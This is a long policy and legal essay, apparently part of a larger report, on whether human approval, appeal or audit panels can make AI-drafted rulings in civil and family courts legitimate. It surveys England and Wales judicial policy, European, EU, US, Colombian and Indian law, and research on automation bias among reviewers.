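Only an approval panel can stop every wrong ruling before it takes effect, but reviewing every draft takes a lot of time. Suppose software drafts 1,000 debt rulings a week and three reviewers each spend ten minutes on every draft. Together they spend 500 hours, as long as one judge would need to decide all the cases alone at half an hour each. A court that adopted AI because it had too few judges would save no time, and would soon want to shorten the reviews. Schwartz (2026), a California judge with about 930 civil cases and a third of one research attorney's time, describes this shortage in *Beyond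 chatbots*. She wants courts to discuss openly whether AI should propose rulings and on what conditions, one of which is that a judge must genuinely review them.

Reviewers also need the documents behind the draft. D. Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, observes that a reader can catch a non-existent case in 30 seconds, while a real judgment with an invented paragraph "will pass every casual check", according to Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*. An approval panel that saw only the draft would miss the invented paragraph. If the software had left out the borrower's statement that she never opened the account, the panel would miss that too.

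An appeal panel can spend longer on each case if few people appeal. It can also consider the losing side's arguments, which is what Fuller thought a court owes the parties. If the panel reviews the case afresh, it can change any part of the decision, but if it may step in only when the AI's answer was unreasonable, most of the AI's choices will stand. The panel does nothing for people who don't appeal. A borrower who never answered the summons may well not appeal either, so the panel might never see the default judgments that most need checking.

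Auditors don't have to wait for a complaint, and they can find patterns that no single case shows, such as errors that fall mainly on borrowers who write poor English. Schwartz wants courts to keep measuring accuracy, consistency, results on appeal and unequal effects on different groups. But small samples limit what an audit can find. If 30 of 1,000 rulings are wrong and the panel draws 50 at random, it will see one or two wrong rulings on average, and about one time in five it will see none. The people who received the other wrong rulings get no help unless the court looks for similar cases.

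A governing board is even further from the parties. In the Australian state of Victoria, the County Court has a Technology Advisory Committee that considers possible uses of AI and advises the Chief Judge, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Governance to support AI innovation*. The committee has reviewed a pilot of speech-to-text software. India's draft court regulations of June 2026 would give such a board more information, because courts would list all their AI tools in a register and record failures in a database. Chandrachud also wants independent audits and a way for litigants to challenge AI errors such as mistranslations. An opinion article in the Deccan Herald, *Justice in the time of algorithms*, proposes committees of judges, technologists, data protection experts and ethicists who would follow each tool from proposal to monitoring. Such a board could withdraw a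 faulty tool, but a borrower who had already lost because of the tool would still need a court to reopen her case.

The accounts of court AI projects in Brazil, China, Germany, Estonia and the United States mention no standing panel that reviews AI-made rulings, which is weak evidence that none exists. The closest example is the American Arbitration Association, which is not a court and has a single human arbitrator, rather than a panel, review each draft award. In China, supervisors reportedly receive an alert when a judge departs from the AI's recommendation, so this check applies to the judge rather than the AI.

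### The rules in England and Wales

The judiciary of England and Wales has combined case-level review by individual judges with a system-level board. It set out this arrangement on 9 October 2026 in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The approach is to be "cautious but positive", with AI supporting judges' decisions, not replacing them. The statement, which is judicial policy and not an Act of Parliament, guides senior judges who work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on training, pilots, governance and transparency. It complements guidance for individual judges dating from December 2023.

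Under the policy, AI tools must not determine the outcome of a case. Nor may they displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or use of discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Legal Cheek, a British legal news site, reports that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and "remains fully accountable" for it. In the debt claim, a judge who used software to summarise the borrower's defence would have to check the summary against the defence itself.

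A central steering group, chaired by the lead judge for AI, is the "sole route for oversight" of how the judiciary develops, pilots and deploys AI tools. Nobody can introduce a new product or use until the group has assessed the legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no access to the web. People with concerns about a tool can raise them with the group.

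The judiciary's pilots have so far concentrated on lower-risk work, such as summaries, transcripts, redaction, chronologies and plain-language documents. They also examined how reliable the outputs were and how much human checking they needed. If checking a summary properly takes as long as reading the file, the steering group has a good reason to reject the tool, even if judges are very good at checking.

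Each level makes up for a weakness in the other. A judge may notice that one borrower's denial is missing from a summary, but can't tell from one file whether the tool drops denials in courts across the country. The steering group could find that out if judges report what they catch. Victoria Sharp, another senior English judge, has warned of a "gradual drift" from standardised prompts and summaries to standardised outcomes, according to The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*. Judges who check their own cases one at a time would struggle to see such a drift.

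The Ministry of Justice has a separate AI steering group of senior staff from policy, security, legal and other departments and the courts service, according to Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister vows to reform justice system with AI*. The courts service plans to test J-AI, an assistant that helps judges schedule hearings and flags cases that may need action. A scheduling tool can delay a custody hearing without producing a ruling for a judge to check, so a steering group has to watch for such delays. Because the judiciary and the ministry each have a steering group, they need to be clear about which one is responsible for this.

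These arrangements fall short of an oversight panel for AI-driven decisions. A single judge checks each output, and the steering group approves tools, not rulings. The ban on AI determining outcomes also rules out most of what such a panel would review. It is less clear whether a judge may ask AI to recommend a result and then verify it. Taken alone, the duty to verify outputs would allow this, but a judge who merely approved the recommendation would have let it displace judicial reasoning. None of the pilots that Scottish Legal News lists uses AI to recommend an outcome.

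### Vos, Sales and Birss

Three senior English judges have said publicly how far they think automation could go. Geoffrey Vos expects more of it than the position statement allows. He gave two speeches about it in 2026 as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. The first, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026), was to judges in Edinburgh and drew on a report by Le Club des Juristes, a French legal group. In it, he described setting damages for personal injury as "very much a mechanical or algorithmic exercise" once a machine has access to the relevant recent court decisions. He thinks cost will push courts towards using machines for routine decisions, at first only where the parties agree.

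In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, given in Sydney in August, Vos (2026) added damages for medical negligence and the valuation of shares in shareholder disputes. He also pointed out that people already accept some decisions made by machines. He said eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, 90 percent of them without human intervention.

How mechanical a decision is depends on what remains to be decided. Past cases may show how much courts award for a broken wrist, but someone must first decide whether the accident caused the injury and whether the claimant is exaggerating the pain. Estonia's judges ran into a similar problem with consumer loans, where it was easy to calculate the sum but not to check the lender's conduct.

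Vos would require the parties' fully informed consent and new legislation, and he expects human judges to keep the final appeal on people's basic legal rights. In Sydney he left open whether every case should have such an appeal. But he predicts that if a judge receives 1,000 decisions to check, pressure of time and money will "inevitably lead to judicial approval of the machine's recommendations". He also finds it hard to distinguish machine-made decisions from machine-assisted ones, because AI can produce its assistance much faster than a judge can check it.

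Lord Briggs (2026), a Supreme Court justice, calls the use of AI by courts "the democratic question". According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, he thinks AI might suit small disputes, such as low-value online consumer claims, but that the choice is not for judges to make. If he is right, judges could not authorise AI-driven decisions simply by appointing a panel of their colleagues.

Philip Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, has come closest to proposing an appeal panel. In a speech in November 2026 he suggested that AI could decide cases at first instance "subject to review by a human court", according to Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*. He reasoned that European human rights law already accepts decisions by specialist administrators if judges supervise them adequately, and that people can validly waive some of their fair-trial rights. He was thinking of regulatory,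 planning and welfare decisions, and saw low-value civil disputes as another possible area for experiments, especially where both sides agree. He put serious criminal cases in a very different category.

In the same speech, Sales gave two reasons why the human part of this model might fail. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without adequate checking. He expects it to grow as AI becomes more reliable, until human reviewers do little more than approve the machine's answers. The other is loss of skill. Lawyers learn which cases matter by reading 50 of them, and judges who stop researching and writing for themselves will lose the abilities that checking requires. Courts would then insist on human checks while "eliminating the training through which human beings acquire the capacity" to make them.

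The two problems need different remedies. A smaller caseload may help a reviewer who has the skill but not the time, but it won't help one who never learned to judge the answer. To build that skill, Sales suggests training some lawyers partly without AI and investing heavily in a small group of experts. A reader commenting on Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026) argued that assessing AI output takes the same judgment as assessing other research, so juniors should learn with the tools. That may be true of spotting a weak argument, but it is less convincing for omissions, which a reviewer finds only by doing the research again.

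Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the position statement shortly before he was due to succeed Vos as Master of the Rolls. His position on who decides is the most restrictive of the three, but he does not oppose the technology. In 2023 he became the first judge in Britain known to have written part of a judgment with ChatGPT, which he called "jolly useful". Legal Cheek reports that he took full personal responsibility for the text and explained that ChatGPT had done a task he was about to do himself. He already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable version.

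Birss's explanation sets a high standard for review. He could check the text reliably because he knew enough to write it himself. An approval panel with ten minutes and a draft is much less able to do this, because its members haven't worked out who should win the debt claim. To match Birss, they would have to read the papers and form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, which is close to deciding the case themselves.

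His policy is compatible with the other two judges' predictions, because it governs what courts may do now, while Vos and Sales were discussing what might become acceptable with consent or new law.

### The argument in six premises

None of the three judges argues that a panel would be enough by itself. A full argument for that conclusion needs six premises:

1. The law accepts human review of an AI's ruling as a form of judging.
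2. Human reviewers catch the AI's errors.
3. Several reviewers do better than one.
4. Someone answers for the result.
5. All of this holds in family cases as well as civil ones.
6. The parties and the public accept rulings made this way.

The conclusion is that an oversight panel can make AI-driven decisions in civil and family courts legitimate.

The first premise supports the claim to legal legitimacy. Vos believes an AI can probably never be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that European human rights law guarantees. A defender of panels can reply that the reviewers are the tribunal and the AI only prepares their work. This reply is stronger if the reviewers can decide the whole case afresh than if they only confirm that the AI's answer looks reasonable.

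Moral legitimacy depends heavily on the second premise. A losing party has more reason to obey a ruling if somebody capable of finding a mistake has looked for one. Reviewers must also leave correct rulings alone, since a panel that overturned as many good rulings as bad ones would add expense without making rulings more accurate. Experiments are needed to show whether reviewers catch errors or become the rubber stamp that Sales fears.

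The third premise also supports moral legitimacy, and it is the reason to have a panel instead of a single judge. The premise holds only if the members don't all make the same mistakes. Three people who read the same defective summary may well miss the same denial. Such shared errors limit what extra members can add.

Accountability, the fourth premise, supports both legal and moral legitimacy. Legal legitimacy requires a decision-maker whose ruling the parties can appeal, and moral legitimacy requires that anyone harmed by a mistake receive an explanation and a correction. Chandrachud describes a judgment as an exercise of public power by someone who has taken an oath, gives reasons and answers for them through appeals. The English policy names the responsible judge. A three-member panel, a software company and a governing board could each blame another unless the court's rules specify who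 must answer for what.

The fifth premise brings family cases into the argument and affects all three kinds of legitimacy. If it is false, a panel might still be enough for debt claims. But anyone reviewing a custody ruling can rarely prove later that it was right or wrong, so it is hard to show that reviewers catch errors. The child may also settle into a new home before an appeal panel meets.

The sixth premise is about perceived legitimacy. Vos holds that justice is as much about people's confidence in the system as about precise outcomes. But public confidence alone can't make a ruling lawful or right, and people might trust a panel that checks almost nothing. Consent before the case is different, because a party who freely chooses a machine after a full explanation has given a reason to be bound by its result. A defendant who ignores a summons hasn't consented.

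Even if each premise is true of some panel, the conclusion doesn't follow unless one arrangement satisfies them all. An appeal panel that decides cases afresh fits the first premise well, but it catches errors only in the cases that reach it. An audit panel may find errors nobody has complained about, but it checks only a sample, so it doesn't judge the other cases. A court could combine several forms, as England and Wales have combined individual review with a steering group, but running them all would use some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

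The six premises also don't require a hearing. A panel could catch most errors, answer for its rulings and have the public's trust without reading what the borrower wrote. If Fuller is right, the argument therefore needs a seventh premise, that the reviewers consider each party's case and can change the result because of it.

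## Whether the law accepts a ruling that humans only review

A panel can give an AI-driven decision legal legitimacy only if the law treats the panel's review as judging. European human rights law, EU regulations, the US Constitution and recent rules from Colombia and India all leave the final decision to a human. It is much less certain how far that human may rely on an answer the AI has already produced.

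### Article 6 and the human tribunal

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries. It entitles anyone whose "civil rights and obligations" are in dispute, as in a debt claim or custody case, to a fair hearing without undue delay, normally in public. The tribunal must be independent, impartial and established by law.

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the treaty, held in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020) that a tribunal consists of judges whom the state selects on merit, for their competence and integrity. In *Van de Hurk v. the Netherlands* (1994), it held that a tribunal must properly examine the parties' submissions, arguments and evidence. The Court doesn't always require an oral hearing, and has accepted decisions made without one where the written file was enough to settle the dispute.

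Software can hardly be a judge of this kind, which supports Vos's doubt that an AI could be such a tribunal. Judges on an approval panel can more plausibly claim to be the tribunal themselves, but they would still have to examine the evidence. If three judges approve and sign a draft ruling against the borrower without reading her statement that she never opened the account, nobody has examined that evidence.

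An appeal panel faces a further difficulty because the AI issues the ruling and humans look at it only if someone objects. Sales defended this model by comparing it with decisions made by officials under judges' supervision. *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), a case about disciplinary proceedings against two doctors, supports the comparison. The court held that a body that does not satisfy Article 6 may decide first if a court with "full jurisdiction", including the power to reconsider the facts, can then review the decision.

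A year later, in *De Cubber v. Belgium*, the court declined to apply the same reasoning to an ordinary trial court. One of the trial judges had earlier investigated the defendant, and the court held that the chance of an appeal did not excuse the trial court from being impartial itself. *De Cubber* was a criminal case, and the court has since accepted that a higher court can sometimes repair an earlier defect. Even so, the ruling makes Sales's model harder to defend for debt claims, which ordinary courts decide, than for the planning and welfare decisions he mainly had in mind.

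A state can avoid the problem by automating only a step short of a trial. An EU regulation of 2006 on cross-border payment orders allows courts to examine a creditor's application by an automated procedure. The debtor then has 30 days to oppose the order without giving reasons. If she does, the claim normally continues as an ordinary civil case. Estonia's domestic payment order follows the same pattern. Her objection ends the order without any review, which protects her better than an appeal in which she must show that the machine was wrong, though it gives little protection to a debtor who never opens the letter.

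The European Court of Human Rights does not appear to have ruled on a judgment that an AI system recommended or issued.

### The Council of Europe's guidelines

The closest thing to an official reading of Article 6 for AI is the *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ). CEPEJ is a body of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention. The guidelines do not bind courts, but judges may well consult them when a case arises.

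Under the guidelines, courts should not delegate decisions, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to generative AI. They may use it only for auxiliary or preparatory work, and its outputs are never binding. Judges may opt out of receiving suggestions and need not justify departing from them. In the Chinese system, by contrast, departures reportedly count in judges' performance reviews. Courts should guarantee "meaningful access to a human judge" and prohibit fully automated judicial decisions. The guidelines also give parties a right to know which parts of a ruling AI assisted, which requires more disclosure than the Los Angeles and Riverside courts have accepted.

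In another passage, which a defender of panels could cite, CEPEJ calls for mandatory human review of AI-assisted decisions. This review is in addition to the ban on delegation, so a judge who reviews a ruling that the AI reasoned out alone has met the review requirement but may still have broken the ban.

The guidelines would allow AI drafts in simple cases. They propose introducing AI gradually. In the last phase, it could draft rulings in highly standardised procedures, while humans analyse the case, decide it and approve every output. CEPEJ suggests pilots in payment orders, claims for fixed sums and small trials where all the evidence is in documents. The card company's claim would fit if the borrower disputed only the arithmetic, but it fits less well if the court has to decide whether to believe her when she says she never opened the account.

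This plan does not cover custody. For matters involving minors, the guidelines require "full human judicial intervention" and limit generative AI to technical support, so it cannot recommend where a child should live.

Courts are still some way from the last phase. In October 2025, CEPEJ surveyed its court technology contacts and received 33 responses. Forty-six percent confirmed that courts used generative AI, mostly for summaries and editorial help, and none reported using it for numerical estimates of case outcomes.

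### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them, as a court judgment does, or affects them similarly seriously. The GDPR covers civil courts, but data protection authorities cannot supervise their judicial work, so a borrower would probably have to raise Article 22 in her own case or on appeal.

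Article 22 allows a fully automated decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person gives explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A parliament could therefore automate some debt rulings without breaching Article 22, though Article 6 of the Convention would still apply.

The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 made it much less safe to assume that, because of the word "solely", one human signature is enough to take a decision outside the article. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender had refused a consumer a loan after receiving a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency explained its method only in outline and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

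The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. The judges also worried that treating the score as only preparation would leave a gap in protection, because the consumer could not use Article 22 against SCHUFA and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

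The reasoning extends fairly naturally to a court in which a panel approves nearly everything an AI recommends. The recommendation would then look like the decision, and the panel's approval like the lender's letter of refusal. Evidence that members spent a minute on each file would support this better than a high approval rate alone, which could also mean that the recommendations were mostly right.

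The Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment on credit scores may not apply to courts that use AI, for two reasons. SCHUFA was a separate company from the lender that used its score, while a court controls both the tool and the ruling. Judges must also by law reach their own conclusion and give reasons, which lenders need not do. The Court of Justice has not decided whether the judgment covers an AI recommendation to a judge.

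EU data protection authorities have tried to define what makes human involvement meaningful. Under their joint guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, oversight should be carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and should not be a "token gesture". In 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, added a practical checklist for judging whether human intervention works, according to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026). The checklist is addressed to those institutions, not to national courts.

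### Court tools under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, permits AI systems it classes as high-risk but imposes its strictest duties on them. These include systems meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to specific facts. A tool like Learned Hand would fall into this class if a European court bought it to draft rulings. The Act's preamble adds that final decision-making must remain a "human-driven activity", but a preamble only guides interpretation and doesn't itself create a duty.

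A tool can escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome. The Act lists four kinds of task that may qualify:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improving the result of work that a human has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
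- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing, searching or translating files

Frauke, the German drafting tool, might qualify under the second heading because the judge has already ruled. A tool that summarises the parties' papers is harder to classify. Summarising is preparatory work, but a summary that omits the borrower's denial can change who wins. The exemption never covers a tool that profiles people, so software that rated a parent's reliability would always be high-risk.

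Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also "remain aware" of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

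These duties concern what an overseer is able to do, so a court could satisfy much of Article 14 with a well-trained judge who can override the system but never does. The German technical association VDE explains in *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) that a coming European standard, EN 18229-1, will turn the duties into methods for engineers and managers, so the practical requirements may become more exact.

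Article 14 requires something like a small panel only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The EU's legislators did not extend this requirement to courts, though a court may still appoint three reviewers.

The duties for high-risk court tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, European courts can use these tools without meeting Article 14, though they must still comply with Article 6 and the GDPR.

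Courts must also decide whom to appoint as overseers. The obvious candidates are the judges who use the tool, because they see each output and can reject it. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) examines judges' responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases as overseers and concludes that the task is too big for them alone. Banks proposes a different way of involving judges and argues that it would satisfy the Act and protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

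*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) similarly argues that judges may lack full control over the systems they use, and that courts should therefore set up dedicated oversight bodies that combine human involvement in design with human review.

Both works support system-level oversight. Neither conclusion relieves the judge of deciding the case, which Article 6 requires whatever else an oversight body does.

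### "The one who decides must hear"

In the United States, the main test is the constitutional guarantee of due process. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking someone's property without due process, so the guarantee applies whenever a state court orders a borrower to pay.

*Morgan v. United States* (1936) concerned the maximum fees that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents complained that he had not heard or read the evidence or considered their arguments. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," and the Supreme Court held that an order made the way the agents described would be invalid.

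The Court read "hear" practically. An examiner could take the evidence, subordinates could sift and analyse it, and the parties could argue in writing, but the person deciding still had to consider the evidence and arguments. *Morgan* was about an official acting under a statute that required a "full hearing", but the principle fits a panel well. Members could use an AI summary as the Secretary could use a subordinate's analysis, but they could not treat the AI's consideration of the evidence as their own.

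The case returned to the Court in 1938. The Secretary had adopted findings prepared by the officials who argued the government's side, without giving the agents a chance to respond. The Court struck down the rates again, because a fair hearing includes an opportunity to know and answer the other side's claims. An AI is not an opposing party, so the ruling doesn't apply directly, but it gives a borrower a reasonable argument that she should see the AI's recommendation before the panel adopts it. California's tentative rulings already give that opportunity to parties who know how to use it.

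A third ruling, in 1941, makes the principle hard to enforce. The trial court had allowed the agents to question the Secretary about how closely he had studied the record. The Supreme Court disapproved and compared him to a judge, whom nobody may question about how he reached a decision. A borrower therefore has a right to someone who considers her evidence, but little means of proving that a panel member never opened the file. Computer logs could prove this without any questioning, if the court kept them and let her see them.

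The closest American precedent for reviewing a recommendation is *United States v. Raddatz* (1980). Federal district judges can refer some matters to magistrates, junior judicial officers who hear evidence and recommend a result. Herman Raddatz, charged with a firearms offence, wanted the court to exclude statements he had made to federal agents. The magistrate heard the witnesses, believed the agents and recommended against him. After considering the transcript and the parties' arguments, the district judge accepted the recommendation without hearing the witnesses again.

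The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the judge could decide without holding a fresh hearing. The statute required only that the judge make a fresh determination. The majority found that this also satisfied due process, since the judge kept full power to accept, reject or change the recommendation.

*Raddatz* shows that human reviewers can start from someone else's recommendation and work from a written record. But the magistrate in that case was a judicial officer who had watched the witnesses testify. The majority warned that a judge who rejected a magistrate's view of the witnesses' credibility without hearing them would raise serious questions. If an AI reads written statements and a panel reviews the same statements, no human has seen a witness at any stage.

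The statute at issue in *Raddatz* also requires fresh review only of the points to which a party objects. In *Thomas v. Arn* (1985), the Supreme Court confirmed that if nobody objects, the statute does not require the judge to review the recommendation at all. A court that applied this rule to AI recommendations would not have to review many of the debt claims in which the borrower says nothing.

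Another case supports fresh review after an imperfect first decision. In *North v. Russell* (1976), a Kentucky police-court judge with no legal training had sentenced a man to jail for drunk driving. The Supreme Court allowed this because the defendant could have an entirely new trial before a judge who was a lawyer. An appeal panel could rely on *North* if it retried the borrower's case, but not if it only looked for serious mistakes in the AI's ruling. Even then, the police judge was a person with lawful authority to judge, which no American court has given software.

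### A $3,000 debt ruling under *Mathews*

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) gives American courts a method for deciding how much procedure is enough. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after considering written material, and he argued that it owed him a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of further safeguards
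3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Eldridge lost because the decision about his benefits depended largely on medical reports, which a person can assess on paper, and because he could have a full hearing later and recover any benefits wrongly withheld.

Suppose a card company sues a woman for $3,000 in a state court. She receives the summons and answers in writing that she never opened the account. An AI system reads the papers and drafts a ruling for the company. Three judges read the papers and the draft, then approve the draft without a hearing.

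Her interest is substantial. Federal law lets most creditors take up to a quarter of a worker's pay after tax. If she takes home $500 a week, the company could collect $125 of it for 24 weeks, before interest and costs. But a later court can order the company to return the money, so her interest is probably weaker than that of someone who could lose a home or a child.

The second factor depends on what the parties dispute. If she says she paid on 3 May and the company denies it, a bank record may settle the matter, and written review carries little risk of error. If she denies opening the account, the ruling may depend on whether the court believes her, or on questions about who lived at the address on the application. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a welfare payments case, the Supreme Court found written submissions unsatisfactory where credibility is at issue, and *Mathews* kept that distinction.

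Some invented figures show how a court might weigh further safeguards. Suppose the AI drafts 1,000 contested rulings and gets 50 wrong, and a panel that reviews only the papers corrects 20 and misses 30. Half-hour hearings in every case would correct another 15 errors and take 500 hours, or about 33 hours per corrected error. If 12 of those 15 errors are in the 200 cases that depend on someone's credibility, hearings in those cases alone would take 100 hours, or about 8 hours per corrected error. Due process is much more likely to require hearings in those 200 cases than in all 1,000.

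The third *Mathews* factor is the government's interest, but here a private company wants the money. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), where a claimant had frozen a man's rights in his home before trial, the Supreme Court looked mainly at the claimant's interest instead. The company wants to be paid promptly and cheaply, but a few weeks' delay costs it little if interest continues to run. The court's interest in clearing its backlog still counts, but less.

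A panel of judges would have a good case for deciding the bank-record dispute on the papers, but a weak case for refusing the woman a hearing about the account. The arrangement would be easier to defend if she could see the AI's draft and reply to it, and if the judges had to decide afresh. This is a prediction, since no American court appears to have applied *Mathews* to a civil judgment that an AI drafted and humans approved.

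The result changes if she never received the summons. In *Peralta v. Heights Medical Center* (1988), a Texas man challenged a default judgment for a hospital debt because nobody had properly notified him of the lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that the judgment violated due process, even if he had no defence to the claim. A panel could not fix that failure by checking the AI's reasoning. If she received notice but didn't respond, the panel would add a check to a procedure in which a clerk can often enter judgment alone.

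*Mathews* also addresses only how much procedure a person is due. State law determines who can exercise a court's power, and many state constitutions guarantee a jury in at least some money claims. A panel of technologists or volunteers would need its own legal basis.

Advice to American courts is stricter about family decisions, though it is not law. According to R Street Institute's *Due Processing*, the National Center for State Courts rates AI drafting of opinions as a moderate risk that requires active checking. The center rates automated decisions about family relations as an unacceptable risk, meaning that courts should not use AI for them even if a human reviews the result.

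### Colombia's test of timing

Colombia's highest constitutional court has ruled on a judgment that a judge wrote using a chatbot. A mother had brought a *tutela*, a fast claim to protect fundamental rights, seeking to have her autistic son's health insurer waive his fees and pay for his transport to treatment. In January 2023, the appeal judge upheld an earlier decision in the boy's favour. He asked ChatGPT legal questions and copied its answers into his judgment.

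In the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), three justices asked whether a judge or a machine had decided the case. They found no breach of due process, because the judge had used ChatGPT after he had reached a reasoned decision. His judgment identified his position, the constitutional rules and a matching precedent, and resolved the claim before introducing the questions to the chatbot. But the justices found that he had not fully met his duties of transparency and responsibility. He had protected the family's privacy by leaving personal details out of his questions.

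Under the ruling, judges in other cases may use AI for administration, for support and for correcting or summarising text, but not to replace the human work of interpreting facts and evidence, giving reasons or making the decision. Doing so would violate the right to one's natural judge, the judge whom the law assigns to the case. The Corte Constitucional stated that this judge must be human. *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural* (Losano, 2026) connects the case to the same right.

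The Colombian test matches the definition of an AI-driven decision used for Frauke and Learned Hand, since both depend on where the outcome came from. An approval panel would have trouble passing this test, because if the AI proposes who should win and reviewers agree, the AI has at least contributed to work that the court reserves for humans. A panel might satisfy the ruling if its members weighed the evidence and reached their own view first. But the court considered only the case of a judge who decided before consulting ChatGPT, so it has not applied these limits to a real panel.

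The justices also had weak evidence of when the judge consulted the chatbot. They relied on the order in which the judgment set out its reasoning, but judges can write paragraphs in any order, so one who consulted a chatbot first could easily produce the same document.

Better evidence sometimes exists, as a criminal case in Colombia shows. The country's Supreme Court protected a defendant's right to an impartial trial after his lawyers found a draft conviction in the electronic file before closing arguments, according to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*. The draft contained an assessment of the evidence and an 18-year prison sentence, and it showed signs of AI use. Having a draft conviction in the file that early would have been a problem even if a human had written all of it.

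The Corte Constitucional ordered the judiciary's administrative council to issue guidance on AI within four months and to circulate the ruling to every court. The council produced a short explainer for that purpose (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024).

### India's draft rules and the Gujarat ban

India's proposed national rules come closer to allowing review of an AI recommendation. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) went out for public comment on 3 June 2026, and a later report in the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still calls them a draft.

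The draft forbids courts from reaching an outcome through algorithms alone or based solely on AI-generated analysis. It also prohibits AI from adjudicating without a human in the loop, which it defines as mandatory human review with a human making the final decision. On questions a judge must decide, AI output is "advisory only" and needs "independent judicial evaluation". No authority may relax these prohibitions.

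Read alone, these provisions would let an AI recommend a result if a judge then evaluated the case independently. Another provision may forbid this, because it bars courts from using AI for "dispute-outcome prediction". A supplier could argue that proposing the right answer differs from predicting what a judge will do, but the software might produce the same text for either purpose. The draft also bans AI scoring of a party's credibility, so an AI recommendation could not lawfully rest on a score for whether the borrower was telling the truth.

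The draft's general duty of verification requires the responsible officer to take reasonable care to check AI output before a court uses it, but the officer can skip the check by recording reasons in writing. The officer remains accountable either way. For rulings, the ban on deciding without independent judicial evaluation should limit this power, but the draft doesn't explain how the two provisions interact.

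Committees in the Supreme Court of India and each High Court would approve AI tools, monitor them and direct audits. Each committee would have at least three judges and meet at least once every three months. The Supreme Court combines these controls with a presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption, so an authority that refused a tool would have to record its reasons.

The Gujarat High Court, by contrast, has adopted a policy for its own judges and the state's district courts that bars anyone from using AI to write or substantially compose a judgment, "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge", as reported in Business Standard's *Gujarat HC bars use of AI for decision-making, drafting of judgment*. According to The Indian Express' *Gujarat High Court issues AI policy*, judges may use AI to improve the language and structure of an order if the legal reasoning remains entirely theirs,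 and violations count as professional misconduct. The English position statement also bars AI from determining outcomes, but it relies on judges to verify AI's other outputs. Under Gujarat's rule, review doesn't make an AI-written judgment permissible, even with two more reviewers.

### What no court has decided

| Law | Settled | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6 of the Convention | A tribunal of judges must examine each side's case | Whether judges who start from an AI's proposed outcome have done so |
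| Article 22 of the GDPR | A credit score is a decision if a lender relies on it heavily | Whether a recommendation to a judge can be one too |
| US due process | A judge may adopt a human magistrate's recommendation after fresh review on paper | Whether software can take the magistrate's place |
| Colombian constitutional law | A judge may consult a chatbot after deciding, subject to other duties | What proof of timing a court should demand |

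The AI Act's wording on the classification of court tools is settled, but no court has interpreted the exemption for preparatory tasks. India's national rules are not yet in force.

A court asked to approve an oversight panel would probably look first at what its members did. Reviewers have a defensible claim to be the tribunal under Article 6 if they read the whole file, can change any part of the result and form their own view. *Raddatz* partly supports that claim in the United States. Checking a draft only for obvious mistakes is not enough to support it.

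## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

The argument for panels depends heavily on its second premise, that human reviewers catch the AI's errors. Williams explains that reviewers use a tool well if they accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones, so a test of reviewers must measure how often they do each. Researchers have measured both rates for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics. For legal AI, they have mostly counted the tools' mistakes without measuring how many a human reader would notice. New York's court rules still rely on careful human review.

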